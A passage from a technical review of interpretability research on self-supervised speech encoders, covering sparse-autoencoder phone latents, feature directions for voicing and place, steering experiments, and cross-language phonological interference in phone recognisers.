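For WavLM, 64 active latents per frame were about as good as the original 768 numbers, and 256 were better. This may be because the recogniser had six times as many inputs. For HuBERT, even the best SAE was slightly worse than the original vectors. For wav2vec 2.0, the best phone error rate was a relative 17% or so higher than with the original vectors. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because wav2vec 2.0's top layers correlate less with phone labels.

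The active latents have to represent the speaker, the pitch and everything else in the vector as well as the phone, because the SAE is trained only to reconstruct the vector. These numbers therefore don't show that a phone needs 64 latents. The steady improvement from k = 32 to k = 256 does show that some useful phonetic information is in latents outside the 32 most active. In contrast, speaker identification with 4,608 latents on WavLM was most accurate at k = 32 (58%) and fell to 53% at k = 256.

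Peng and colleagues did not label individual latents, but they measured how much information the latents contain about 39 phones. For each latent, they recorded only whether it was active (zᵢ = 1) or not (zᵢ = 0), and calculated

I(z; y) = Σᵢ [H(zᵢ) − H(zᵢ | y)]

where y is the phone label and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Each term is the reduction in uncertainty about one latent when the phone is known. For WavLM, the totals range from roughly 100 to 275 bits, depending on the dictionary size and k.

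But identifying one of 39 phones takes at most log₂ 39, or 5.3 bits, so the latents together can't contain more than that about the phone. The formula adds up the information in each latent as if the latents were independent, and therefore counts the same information many times. Peng and colleagues justify this by noting that any two latents share almost no information. But 4,608 latents form over ten million pairs, and even tiny overlaps can add up.

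The totals can be read as a measure of how much the latents repeat information about phones. If the 39 phones were equally common, a set of 39 perfect latents, one for each phone, would contribute 6.7 bits, so a total of 100 to 275 bits is equivalent to between 15 and 41 such sets. The actual number of latents per phone could be quite different, because most latents are imperfect and a latent for a broad class such as voicing can contribute more bits than a latent for a single phone. Still, the dictionary clearly has more phone-related latents than one for each phone.

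A comparison of seven audio encoders had a similar result. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues found that the evidence for a label was concentrated in an average of about eight latents in CLAP-HTSAT, an encoder trained to match sounds with written descriptions. In speech encoders, the evidence was spread over larger and more polysemantic sets of latents. The study covers tasks such as recognising sound events, music and emotion, so its results may not apply to phones. For example, a latent that detected [m] perfectly would be active in both angry and happy speech, so it would look polysemantic to someone sorting recordings by emotion.

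Batra and colleagues also found that when they corrupted the audio, the overall direction of Whisper-small's vectors stayed stable, but the latents their classifiers relied on stopped activating. Phone latents identified in clean audiobook recordings may therefore not work in noisy recordings. Aparin and colleagues mixed noise or music into a small share of their training audio, but tested the phone labels only on LibriTTS.

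### What changes with another random seed

Because latents depend on the SAE as well as the encoder, a latent for [m] might appear in only one of several SAE training runs. It would then be hard to describe the latent as HuBERT's own unit for [m].

Aparin and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs on HuBERT with a different random seed. They compared every latent with those from the first set using the intersection over union, which is the number of frames on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. A value above 0.5 counted as a match. They used the same measure to compare HuBERT's latents with Whisper's. The table shows how many of the 6,144 latents had a match on 500 LibriSpeech recordings:

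| Layer | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT with two seeds | 419 (7%) | 1,768 (29%) | 2,930 (48%) | 4,295 (70%) | 3,164 (51%) |
| HuBERT and Whisper | 50 (1%) | 95 (2%) | 65 (1%) | 125 (2%) | 180 (3%) |

The paper's summary reports over 50% stability across seeds, but only the last two of these five layers reach that level. There is no such comparison for Whisper. Some of the instability may come from unfinished training rather than the seed, since only 4,340 of HuBERT's latents at layer 12 kept a match between the halfway point and the end of a single training run.

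A threshold of 0.5 is fairly strict. If two latents are each active on 1,000 frames and share 600 of them, their score is 600 / 1,400, or 0.43, which is not a match. A difference in timing alone can prevent a match. If both latents are active for five frames during every [m], but one starts two frames later, they share three frames out of seven, which again gives 0.43. There would also be no match if HuBERT had one latent for [m] and Whisper had three, each active in a third of the cases.

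The 180 matches between HuBERT and Whisper therefore mean that a latent from one model usually has no close counterpart in the other, not that the models share only 3% of their phonetic information. This fits the earlier comparison of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which found similar sets of directions but different individual neurons.

Studies of text models suggest that the speech results are not unusual. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than those with an L1 penalty. The paper concludes that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's vectors, rather than a list of the units the model uses.

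Latents that don't recur across seeds may still reflect something real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that such latents have little effect individually but belong to small groups of directions that do recur, and that each SAE divides these groups differently. In a speech encoder, one SAE might have latents for [m] and [n], while another covers the same two directions with latents for nasality and bilabial place. The two pairs of latents wouldn't match each other, although both describe the same part of the vector. The group of directions would then be a better candidate for a unit that HuBERT itself uses than any single latent.

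A match between two SAEs also does not guarantee that a latent is a unit of the encoder, because SAEs trained with the same objective share a bias toward sparse descriptions. If HuBERT represented [m] as bilabial plus nasal, both SAEs might replace this with a single latent for [m]. That latent would be stable across seeds but would be a product of the method.

Another check compares trained SAEs with partly random ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. In language models, SAEs with some parts fixed at random scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Neither Parra nor Aparin and colleagues tried such a baseline on speech. One could fix the latents' directions at random, train the rest of the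 SAE, and repeat the phone labelling on LibriTTS. If accuracy stayed close to 0.9, the original score would be poor evidence that training had found HuBERT's or Whisper's phone units.

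## Directions that stand for voicing, nasality and place

An encoder can represent voicing as a direction, without having a neuron, dimension or latent for it. The vectors for voiced sounds would then all differ from those for voiceless sounds by the same amounts in the same dimensions, even if each of those dimensions also varies with place and speaker.

Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested this idea on the large, 24-block versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. None had been fine-tuned on transcripts.

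### Arithmetic with phones

[b] differs from [p] only in voicing, and [d] differs from [t] in the same way. If voicing is a direction, the step from [t] to [d] should equal the step from [p] to [b], so that

[b] ≈ [d] − [t] + [p]

Here are four invented vectors with three dimensions each:

| Phone | A | B | C | A − B + C | −A + B + 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [t] | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| [d] | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
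| [p] | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| [b] | 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

Subtracting [t] from [d] gives (1, −1, 1). Adding this to [p] gives (2, 1, 6), which is [b]. The weighted sum A − B + C separates the phones by voicing, with 4 for both voiceless phones and 7 for both voiced ones. No single dimension can do this, because [t] and [b] have the same values in A and B, and in C the voiced phones (4 and 6) alternate with the voiceless ones (3 and 5). The last column separates the phones by place in the same way, with 5 for alveolar and 11 for bilabial.

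### The 236 quadruplets and the success test

To find more sets of four phones like this, Choi and colleagues used PanPhon, which gives each phone a value for 21 properties: + (present), − (absent) or 0 (not applicable). Four phones qualify if the first differs from the second in exactly the same values as the third differs from the fourth. For example, [b], [p], [d] and [t] qualify, but [b], [p], [z] and [t] don't, because [z] and [t] also differ in manner.

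In TIMIT's test recordings, 43 phones were frequent enough to use, and they formed 236 quadruplets covering 16 of the 21 properties. The paper counts reorderings of the same four phones separately, so the 236 probably come from about 59 distinct groups.

The test uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For [b], it works like this:

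1. Average the frames of each phone in the recordings, so that every spoken example has one vector.
2. Pick random examples of [d], [t] and [p], calculate [d] − [t] + [p], and measure its similarity to a random [b]. Average this over 1,000 draws.
3. Measure the average similarity between two examples of [b], and between [b] and random other phones.
4. Count a success if the prediction is more similar to [b] than random other phones are, but less similar than another [b] is. The 99% confidence intervals must not overlap.

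The spectral baselines were a mel spectrogram, the kind of input Whisper uses, and MFCCs, a compact description of the spectrum's shape.

| Input to the test | Best layer | Success rate on TIMIT |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | last | 94% |
| WavLM | last | 92% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | middle | 61% |
| MFCCs | | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | | 0% |

WavLM also did well on recordings from 95 other languages. In English, its success rate peaked within the first ten layers, peaked again between layers 10 and 20, and was highest in the last layer. Vowel quadruplets contributed to the first peak, and consonant quadruplets to the first two. Choi and colleagues suggest that a vowel can be identified from a short stretch of sound, while the cues to a consonant extend into its neighbours, so the encoder needs more layers to collect them. The encoders did worse when Choi and colleagues removed these neighbours by cutting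 each phone out of the recording before encoding it.

The same cut raised the MFCCs' success rate from 19% to 67%, probably because it changed how the measurements were normalised. Much of the arithmetic may therefore already hold in the sound itself.

### What the success rate leaves open

Random other phones are an easy standard to beat, since most of them are nothing like [b]. Suppose an encoder has no direction for voicing or place. All its stops share one component of strength 2, and each phone also has a component of its own, of strength 1, at right angles to everything else. If one in eight of the other phones is a stop, the similarities to [b] are:

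| Compared with [b] | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Random other phones, on average | 0.10 |
| [d] − [t] + [p] | 0.68 |
| [p] alone | 0.80 |
| Another [b], with no variation between examples | 1.00 |

The prediction, [d] − [t] + [p], passes the test, although [p] alone is closer to [b]. A stricter test would require the prediction to be closer to [b] than either [p] or [d] is.

The test can also fail when the arithmetic holds exactly for the average vectors. Suppose each example of a phone deviates randomly from its average by a squared distance of n. The prediction combines three examples, so its squared distance from a fourth, an example of [b], is 4n. The squared distance from that [b] to an example of another phone is 2n + D, where D is the squared distance between the two phones' averages. If D is less than 2n, the other phone is closer to [b] than the prediction is, and the test fails.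 Cosine similarity behaves much the same way when all the vectors share a large component. A low score can therefore mean that examples of the same phone vary too much. In the later layers of wav2vec 2.0, all the similarities approached 1, as they would with a large outlier dimension like the one Rosina Fernandez and colleagues found in XLSR-53.

A second test in the paper avoids both problems by averaging the vectors of each phone and checking whether [b] − [p] resembles [d] − [t] more than it resembles mismatched differences. In the invented encoder without a voicing direction, [b] − [p] and [d] − [t] would have nothing in common. The real encoders again did better than the spectral baselines, which is firmer evidence for shared directions than the 94%. But only 36 of the TIMIT quadruplets were usable. The scores also usually peaked in the middle layers, so the last layer's lead depends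 on the test.

### Turning voicing up and down

If voicing is a direction, moving a vector part of the way along it might produce a partly voiced sound. Choi and colleagues calculated the direction v as the average vector of all voiced consonants minus the average of all voiceless ones. They then changed the frames of one phone in the output of WavLM's last layer:

r′ = r + λv

With λ = 1, the frame moves by the full average difference between voiced and voiceless consonants. A negative λ moves it towards voiceless. To hear the result, they trained a vocoder, a network that turns WavLM's vectors back into audio. They did this for 3,000 recordings, with λ chosen at random between −5 and 5, and repeated it for seven other articulatory features:

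| Direction | Measurement | Expected change as λ increases |
|---|---|---|
| High vowel | first formant | falls |
| Low vowel | first formant | rises |
| Back vowel | second formant | falls |
| Rounded vowel | second formant | falls |
| Nasal | width of the first formant | falls |
| Sonorant (air flows freely, as in [l] and [m]) | harmonics-to-noise ratio, or how regular the sound wave is | rises |
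| Strident (loud hiss, as in [s]) | centre of the spectrum | rises |
| Voiced | centre of the spectrum | falls |

All eight measurements changed gradually in the expected direction. Sounds that already had a property sometimes changed little when the researchers added more of it. For example, sonorants hardly became more sonorant.

The nasality result is hard to interpret because the researchers expected and found a narrower first formant, but according to the paper's appendix, nasal sounds have a wider one. Spectrograms are better evidence. Adding the nasal direction to [b] weakened the burst at its release and introduced the low murmur typical of [m]. Adding the voicing direction made vocal cord vibration start earlier, and at high values it started during the closure. The rounding direction lowered the formants of [i], which moves it towards the vowel in French "tu", which English lacks.

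With λ = 0, the vocoder reproduced the original measurements closely. Directions calculated from MFCCs, with a vocoder trained on MFCCs, had little or no effect. These controls make it unlikely that the procedure would work with just any speech representation. However, the researchers used only one vocoder design, and they measured the audio without asking listeners which phone they heard. *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces* (2026) describes a similar experiment on average pitch and intensity with another vocoder, HiFi-GAN, which could also be used to check the phonetic directions.

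### Graded and on-off coding

A graded direction would suit real speech because it can place a partly voiced English [b] between a typical [p] and a fully voiced [b]. A rule that counts a neuron as either active or inactive loses this difference. One graded direction can also cover every degree of voicing, which affects how many units an encoder needs.

However, the gradual changes in the audio don't prove that WavLM grades voicing in ordinary speech. Its vectors might form two tight clusters, one voiced and one voiceless, and a vocoder would probably still turn a vector from the gap between them into an intermediate sound. It would be more informative to do the reverse, changing the sound gradually and checking whether the vector changes gradually or jumps. *Sylber* (2024) applies this idea to several speech encoders, using simulated speech that changes step by step from one rhyming word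 into another. The vectors of Sylber, an encoder for syllables, were categorical, so gradual coding isn't inevitable.

### Previous, current and next phone in one frame

A frame's vector also contains information about neighbouring phones, which could be confused with information about the current one. If the encoder used the same voicing direction for both, a frame of [ɛ] in "met" could have a high value along it because the vowel is voiced or because the preceding [m] is. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, by Choi and several of the same colleagues, examines how the encoders separate a phone's features from those of its neighbours.

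The researchers first repeated the arithmetic with only the central frame of each phone. This worked about as well as averaging over all the phone's frames, and often better, so averaging within a phone did not create the effect. They then tested whether the central frame also carries information about neighbouring phones, for example by comparing frames whose previous phone was [b], [p], [d] or [t], whatever the current phone was. In the later layers, the arithmetic worked for some quadruplets of phones immediately before or after the current one. The success rate was close to zero for phones two positions away.

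For the last layer of WavLM, a separate voicing direction was calculated for the current phone and for each of the two phones before and after it. Directions for different positions were nearly at right angles. This rules out a single voicing direction shared by all positions, although most pairs of unrelated directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions are also nearly at right angles. The directions were shorter for phones further away, so a neighbour's voicing changes the vector less than the current phone's does.

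The switch from one position to the next follows the phone boundaries rather than a fixed number of frames. The test used eleven frames around each boundary where a property such as voicing changed. Frames before the boundary were closer to the direction for "the next phone is voiced", while frames after it were closer to the direction for "this phone is voiced". On average, the two matches were equally close at the boundary that human annotators had marked in TIMIT.

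The training task may explain this arrangement, since predicting a hidden stretch of audio requires information about the sounds before and after it. The arrangement also makes a phone's voicing harder to remove from the encoder, because the frames on either side encode it in other directions.

### Phonological activation mapping

If these directions capture most of what distinguishes phones, a recogniser should be able to identify phones from them alone. In *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping*, Bharadwaj, Choi and colleagues (2026) built such a recogniser on the last layer of WavLM, without changing WavLM itself.

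For each PanPhon property, they calculated one direction for + and one for −, and added a few more for silence and for the closure and release of stops. A frame's activation on direction i is

mᵢ = 4 × (r · vᵢ − αᵢ) / λᵢ

where r · vᵢ is the frame's weighted sum along the direction, αᵢ is the midpoint between the averages with and without the property, and λᵢ is the distance between those averages. An average frame with the property therefore gets 2, and an average frame without it gets −2. A fixed curve turns these into about 0.88 and 0.12.

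A phone's score is the mean activation of the properties it should have. Suppose a frame has activations of 0.9 for voiced, 0.9 for nasal, 0.1 for non-nasal and 0.8 for labial. On these properties alone, [m] scores (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.87 and [b] scores (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6, so the program chooses [m]. It places boundaries where the activations change quickly, using the mel spectrogram as a secondary cue.

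The method has about 47,000 parameters, or as many as 46 directions with 1,024 numbers each. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared it with a copy of WavLM that they fine-tuned in full, with 316 million parameters, to transcribe phones. Both used the TIMIT training recordings. The error rate here is a phone error rate in which confusing similar phones costs less:

| Test recordings | Directions | Fine-tuned WavLM |
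|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | 22.9 | 7.2 |
| L2-ARCTIC (non-native English) | 22.6 | 15.3 |
| Speech Accent Archive | 23.4 | 11.8 |

About half of the errors on TIMIT came from wrong boundaries. With hand-marked boundaries, the error rate fell from 22.9 to 11.1. The program missed 57% of the boundaries between two vowels or between a vowel and a sound like [w], where the activations probably change too gradually. It also often split stops in two.

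About 46 directions therefore contain enough information to get close to the right phone most of the time. The method also needs very little labelled speech, since results were about the same with 18 training recordings (less than a minute of audio) as with all 4,620. The labels therefore probably taught the program little that was not already in WavLM. But the fine-tuned model did better, so using the directions this way doesn't extract everything WavLM can provide.

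### How averaging can create a direction

Subtracting the average of the voiceless phones from the average of the voiced ones always produces a direction, even if the encoder has no direction for voicing. If [p], [b], [t] and [d] each had its own dimension, the result would be (−½, ½, −½, ½), which separates the two groups perfectly. The same method would split these phones into any other two groups equally well, such as [p] and [d] against [b] and [t]. Separating the phones used to compute the averages is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has a voicing direction.

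The angles between directions can also be misleading. Choi and colleagues found that the directions for nasal, sonorant and voiced are similar, and that those for high and low vowels are opposite, as a linguist would expect. But if all phones were equally common and had unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between two feature directions would equal the correlation between the features' labels. For the eight consonants [p], [b], [m], [t], [d], [n], [k] and [g], nasality and voicing would have a similarity of 0.45 simply because both nasals are voiced.

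This overlap distorts the averages even in an encoder with true directions. Both nasals in that list are voiced, but only half of the other six consonants are, so the calculated "nasality" direction would also include half of the voicing direction. Using a single pair, such as [m] and [b], avoids this mixture, but the resulting direction also includes any other differences between those two phones. Directions from single pairs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with those from all phones, while directions from random samples of 256 examples with the property and 256 without it matched the all-phone directions almost exactly.

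A better check is to apply a direction to phones that weren't used to calculate it. If a voicing direction calculated from [p], [b], [t] and [d] also separates [k] from [g], it reflects something the phones share. Bharadwaj and colleagues did something close to this, using recordings from other languages with hand-marked boundaries. Their error rate was 6.4 for phones that occur in TIMIT and 9.4 for phones that don't. An encoder with a separate, unrelated vector for each phone could not have achieved this. However, some of the new phones may just sound like familiar ones, and the scoring is lenient on near misses.

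### Selective neurons and shared directions

An encoder can have both selective neurons and directions that stand for features. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of weights by its activation and adds the result to x, the vector that passes between blocks, so each neuron changes x along its own direction.

Suppose a block has three neurons, each active for one nasal consonant:

| Neuron active for | What it adds to x |
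|---|---|
| [m] | nasality + bilabial place |
| [n] | nasality + alveolar place |
| [ŋ] | nasality + velar place |

Several neurons can together write a nasality direction even if none of them represents nasality. A single neuron for nasality could produce the same direction. In both cases the direction can be spread over all the dimensions of x, which fits Sadov's finding that neurons in Whisper correspond to recognisable sounds but single dimensions don't. Comparing each neuron's output weights with the nasality direction would show which arrangement an encoder uses.

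Neurons may also seem less polysemantic when judged by what they add to x. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons in language models contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. A speech neuron active for both [m] and a humming engine might likewise add only nasality to x, but this would have to be measured.

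### Whether a recogniser uses the directions

The encoders in the arithmetic test had no output layer for text, so there were no transcripts that the arithmetic could change. However, Choi and colleagues found that the arithmetic worked better in two phone recognisers fine-tuned from XLSR-53, a multilingual encoder, than in XLSR-53 itself. Learning to recognise phones seems to strengthen the directions, but the recognisers' output might still depend on other information in the same vectors.

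In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network uses the directions that stand for phonemes. Their network has no audio input. It reads a word as a sequence of phonemes, stores it in one vector and repeats it. To change the /n/ in "ant" to /s/, they added the difference between the two phonemes to the stored vector, adjusted for position, and checked whether the network produced "ast". The edits worked best when the direction for a phoneme rotated with its position in the word. They failed more often when the result broke the sound patterns of English.

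The same could be done with a fine-tuned WavLM by adding the voicing direction to the frames of [p] in "pat" and checking whether the model writes "bat". Both are real words, so a bias towards real words wouldn't favour either. The rest of the transcript should stay the same, and adding a random vector of the same length should not produce "bat". If the model still wrote "pat", its output might depend on voicing information in neighbouring frames, so the experiment should also be run with those frames changed.

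Researchers have made this kind of edit for other purposes. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) describes adding a difference between averages to the frames inside Whisper's encoder to stop Whisper from transcribing words in recordings without speech. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports that moving the vectors of audio-language models along a direction for prosody, such as intonation, changed the models' answers. Without the edit, the models expressed only part of the prosodic information that a probe could read.

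Researchers may also find a direction that has little to do with the errors they want to explain. *ACES* (2026) identifies a set of directions for accent in a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, but removing them did not reduce the accuracy gap between accents.

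## Comparisons across languages

Most of the recordings in the studies so far were in English. An encoder that also processes French could represent [m] in the same way in both languages, or have something separate for each. Researchers call such representations "shared" in three senses, which need different evidence:

- Shared units: a neuron or latent that is active for [m] in English is also active for [m] in French.
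- Transferable directions: a voicing direction calculated from English recordings also separates [k] from [g] in Hindi.
- Language-independent choice: a recogniser writes the same phoneme for the same sound, whichever language it takes the recording to be in.

Feature directions in an encoder can transfer between languages even if the neurons are not shared. For example, the encoder might have one neuron for English [m] and another for French [m], both of which add the same nasal and bilabial directions to the vector.

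### Phone arithmetic in 95 languages

Choi and colleagues repeated their phone arithmetic on VoxAngeles, a set of archive recordings with hand-marked phones. It covers 95 languages from 21 families, but not English, the only language the three encoders were trained on. Of the 468 quadruplets, 316 (68%) include at least one phone missing from the English set.

| Input to the test | English (TIMIT) | 95 other languages |
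|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs | 19% | 19% |
| MFCCs, with each phone cut out first | 67% | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

WavLM's 93% success rate can't come mainly from English phones. Even if it succeeded on all 152 quadruplets made up only of English phones, it must also have succeeded on about 90% of the other 316, which contain at least one non-English phone. By the same calculation, HuBERT's success rate on those 316 could be anywhere from 19% to 67%.

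HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 also did worse than MFCCs taken from isolated phones, so the test gives little evidence that their training on English produced directions that help with other languages.

The gap between HuBERT and WavLM may have more to do with the recordings than with the languages. HuBERT was trained on audiobooks, and TIMIT is also clean read speech. WavLM's training data included spontaneous speech and added noise, which may have made it better suited to archive recordings. Choi and colleagues could not isolate the cause, because the models differ in several ways. Running the test on English speech of similar recording quality would help, because if HuBERT's score also fell by half there, the difference in language would not explain the drop.

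The test covers only common phones, because just 57 of the 567 in VoxAngeles had the 50 examples that Choi and colleagues required. No quadruplet tested "constricted glottis", the PanPhon property that marks ejectives such as [kʼ], so some of the sounds least like English are missing. Some of the phones counted as new may also have been in WavLM's English training data. TIMIT's labels don't mark aspiration, so [pʰ] would count as absent from English, although English speakers use it in words such as "pin".

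The arithmetic also doesn't use a direction from English, since the examples of [d], [t] and [p] all come from VoxAngeles. Another experiment in the paper is closer to a transfer test. Choi and colleagues calculated directions from some VoxAngeles languages, added them to WavLM's vectors for the remaining languages, and turned the result back into audio. The acoustic measurements changed in nearly the same way as in English. The recogniser that Bharadwaj and colleagues built from TIMIT directions is better evidence, because it also worked on other languages, though less well on phones that TIMIT lacks.

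### Tongue and lip positions

*Self-Supervised Models of Speech Infer Universal Articulatory Kinematics* (Cho, Mohamed and colleagues, 2023) used measurements of the mouth instead of phone labels. The recordings came from 62 speakers of English, Mandarin or Italian who had small sensors on the lips, lower teeth and tongue. A linear probe on the encoder's vectors predicted the two-dimensional positions of six sensors.

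The encoders were XLS-R and MMS, two multilingual successors of wav2vec 2.0, and large versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 trained on English, Mandarin, Korean, French or Dutch. Whatever the training language, predictions from the encoders had an average correlation of more than 0.8 with the measured articulator positions, compared with 0.66 for predictions from acoustic measurements such as MFCCs. For native English speakers, the correlation was 0.019 higher with English-trained encoders than with Mandarin-trained ones. For speakers from China who were speaking English, there was no significant difference.

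These probes were fitted to each speaker separately, so they could have used different directions for each language. To test this, Cho and colleagues took one speaker's probe and allowed only a linear adjustment of its 12 outputs to match another's. The adjustment can't add information from the encoder, so a good match means the two probes use much the same directions. The average correlation was about 0.85 or higher between speakers in the same group, and transfer between Italian and native English speakers worked even better. Transfer from English to Mandarin was generally weaker.

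This is good evidence for shared directions for place of articulation, although the transfer test included only two Italian and two Mandarin speakers. It does not cover voicing or nasality, because there were no sensors on the vocal cords or the velum.

### Probes trained separately for each language

Many cross-language studies train a new phone probe for every test language. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, using wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese and tested on those languages and Thai. Phone accuracy followed a similar pattern across the layers in every combination. Around layers 4 to 6, models had a fairly small advantage on the language they were trained on. This advantage was largest for Vietnamese, whose model also had the most training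 audio (13,000 hours, against 960 for English).

The result shows that an encoder trained on one language keeps most of the information needed to identify phones in another. But a new probe can find new directions, so the result doesn't show that the English directions still work. The average may also understate how much information is lost for unfamiliar phones. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (2025) reports that vowels more specific to Dutch, such as [yː] and [øː], were more distinct in a Dutch-trained wav2vec 2.0 than in English or multilingual versions.

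A recogniser that shares one output per phoneme across all its languages is a stricter test, because each output measures the encoder's last vector along a single direction. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning for Speech Recognition*, Conneau, Baevski and colleagues (2020) compared shared outputs with separate outputs for each language in a ten-language version of XLSR. Merging phonemes with the same symbol reduced the number of outputs from 474 to 182. The average phone error rate was 13.8% with merged outputs and 14.1% with separate ones. In a larger model, the rates were 12.2% and 12.4%. A single direction for /m/ can therefore work for several languages without reducing accuracy. However, fine-tuning on all ten languages may have moved their versions of /m/ closer together.

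### Phonological interference

A recogniser can have suitable directions for a sound and still output a different phoneme because of the language it infers. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (Yanuka, Giryes and Alper, 2026) studied this in two phone recognisers, POWSM and PhoneticXeus. Both were trained on about 17,000 hours of transcribed speech in many languages, with only one language per recording.

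For each pair of languages, the researchers divided the phonemes into shared ones, which both languages have, and unshared ones, which only one has. English and French share /t/, but only English has /θ/, the first sound in "think". They then measured recall, the percentage of phonemes in the correct transcript that the recogniser preserved. They used 288 recordings of bilingual speakers who switched languages once within a sentence, and 300 clips made by joining speech in two languages.

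| Recordings | Recogniser | Unshared recall, languages apart | Unshared recall, languages together | Relative loss, unshared | Relative loss, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilingual speakers | PhoneticXeus | 65% | 14% | 79% | 24% |
| Bilingual speakers | POWSM | 59% | 15% | 75% | 21% |
| Joined clips | PhoneticXeus | 58% | 40% | 32% | 3% |
| Joined clips | POWSM | 64% | 18% | 72% | 20% |

Each figure is for the language with the lower recall of the two. For the joined clips, "apart" means that the other half of the clip was in the same language but from a different speaker. The losses in the joined clips come from the change of language, not the change of voice.

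Unshared phonemes might be harder to recognise whatever the neighbouring language. To check this, Yanuka and colleagues compared recognition of the same phoneme next to different languages. German has the vowel /ɪ/ of English "bit" but Spanish doesn't, so interference should reduce recognition of the English vowel more next to Spanish. Across all such phonemes in the joined clips, the odds of correct recognition fell by an extra factor of 2.2 in POWSM and 1.3 in PhoneticXeus when the other language lacked the phoneme.

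The errors are also too large to be differences in notation alone. On average, the replacements were three to four times as far from the original as the other language's closest phoneme. For example, next to French, the English "r" [ɹ] became the French "r" [ʁ], which is made at the back of the mouth, although the articulatory features of [j] (as in "yes") are much closer to those of [ɹ]. This suggests that the recognisers treat the two kinds of "r" as counterparts, even though speakers make them very differently.

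The researchers found a weaker form of the effect in recordings of 43 languages absent from the training data. They trained a probe to estimate which of 16 training languages the recogniser inferred for each language, and ranked the recordings by the strength of that estimate. From the lowest third to the highest, recall of phonemes that the inferred language lacks fell by 5 percentage points in POWSM and 6 in PhoneticXeus, while recall of shared phonemes rose by 2 and 3 points.

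This comparison is observational, and recordings with a strong estimate may differ in other ways. The probe also predicted Thai for 28 or 29 of the 43 languages. Yanuka and colleagues think this is probably because the probe defaults to Thai for unfamiliar speech, not because the languages sound like Thai.

### Editing the inferred language

To test whether the inferred language causes the errors, Yanuka and colleagues changed it inside the encoder while leaving the audio the same:

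1. At each block, average the vectors for each of the 16 languages.
2. Find the directions that separate these averages. Two points lie on a line and three in a plane, so 16 points need at most 15 dimensions. These make up the language subspace.
3. Take a recording in language A and replace the part of each frame that lies in this subspace with the corresponding part of language B's average.

As a formula, the edit to a frame's vector h is

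h ← h − Ph + Pc

where P picks out the part of a vector in the language subspace and c is the average vector of language B. The researchers applied it to the last three of POWSM's nine blocks and the last five of PhoneticXeus's 19. The recordings were all in a single language, so the recognisers started with high recall:

| | POWSM, unshared | POWSM, shared | PhoneticXeus, unshared | PhoneticXeus, shared |
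|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall without an edit | 88.2% | 89.2% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Loss after edit to language B | 77.7 points | 22.9 | 72.8 | 18.2 |
| Loss after edit to the average of all 16 languages | 41.7 | 10.9 | 39.7 | 8.9 |
| Loss after equal shift in a random 15-dimensional subspace | 2.9–3.0 | 0.6 | 4.8–6.2 | 1.5–1.7 |

The edit to language B reduced recall of unshared phonemes by 86 to 88% and recall of shared phonemes by 20 to 26%. Editing a random 15-dimensional subspace had little effect, so the damage depends on which dimensions are changed. The edit to language B also introduced phonemes that only language B uses, at a rate of 7.3 per 100 phonemes in POWSM and 4.6 in PhoneticXeus. An edit to a third language introduced almost none of these.

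About a fifth of the unshared phonemes differed from language B's only in transcription, but rescoring without these differences hardly changed the results.

The phonemes that the recognisers output therefore depend on the language they infer. This suits their training data, in which the language of the rest of the recording was always a reliable clue.

One weakness is that a language's average also reflects which phones it contains. Unlike the English average, the French one includes frames of [ʁ], so the step from English to French may point slightly towards [ʁ]. The researchers limited how often one phoneme could count in each recording, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Calculating the averages only from phonemes that all 16 languages share would show how much of the effect remains.

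The rest of the vector often still contains the information about the original sound. In the recordings of bilingual speakers, Yanuka and colleagues replaced the language part of each frame with an estimate from about two seconds of surrounding audio. Unshared recall rose from 14% to 43% in PhoneticXeus and from 15% to 31% in POWSM. On speech in a single language, the same replacement changed the phone error rate by no more than 0.35 percentage points.

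A similar edit to Whisper's encoder raised its probability of identifying the speech as language B by 0.20 and moved the transcript towards that language. This experiment measured the language of the written text, not individual phonemes.

### Language effects in the last blocks

Edits before block 5 of POWSM or block 11 of PhoneticXeus changed recall by at most 3 percentage points, so the inferred language seems to affect the phonemes mainly in the later blocks. Consistent with this, *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically* (2025) reports better recognition from earlier layers of Whisper's encoder for five of seven languages that Whisper does not explicitly support.

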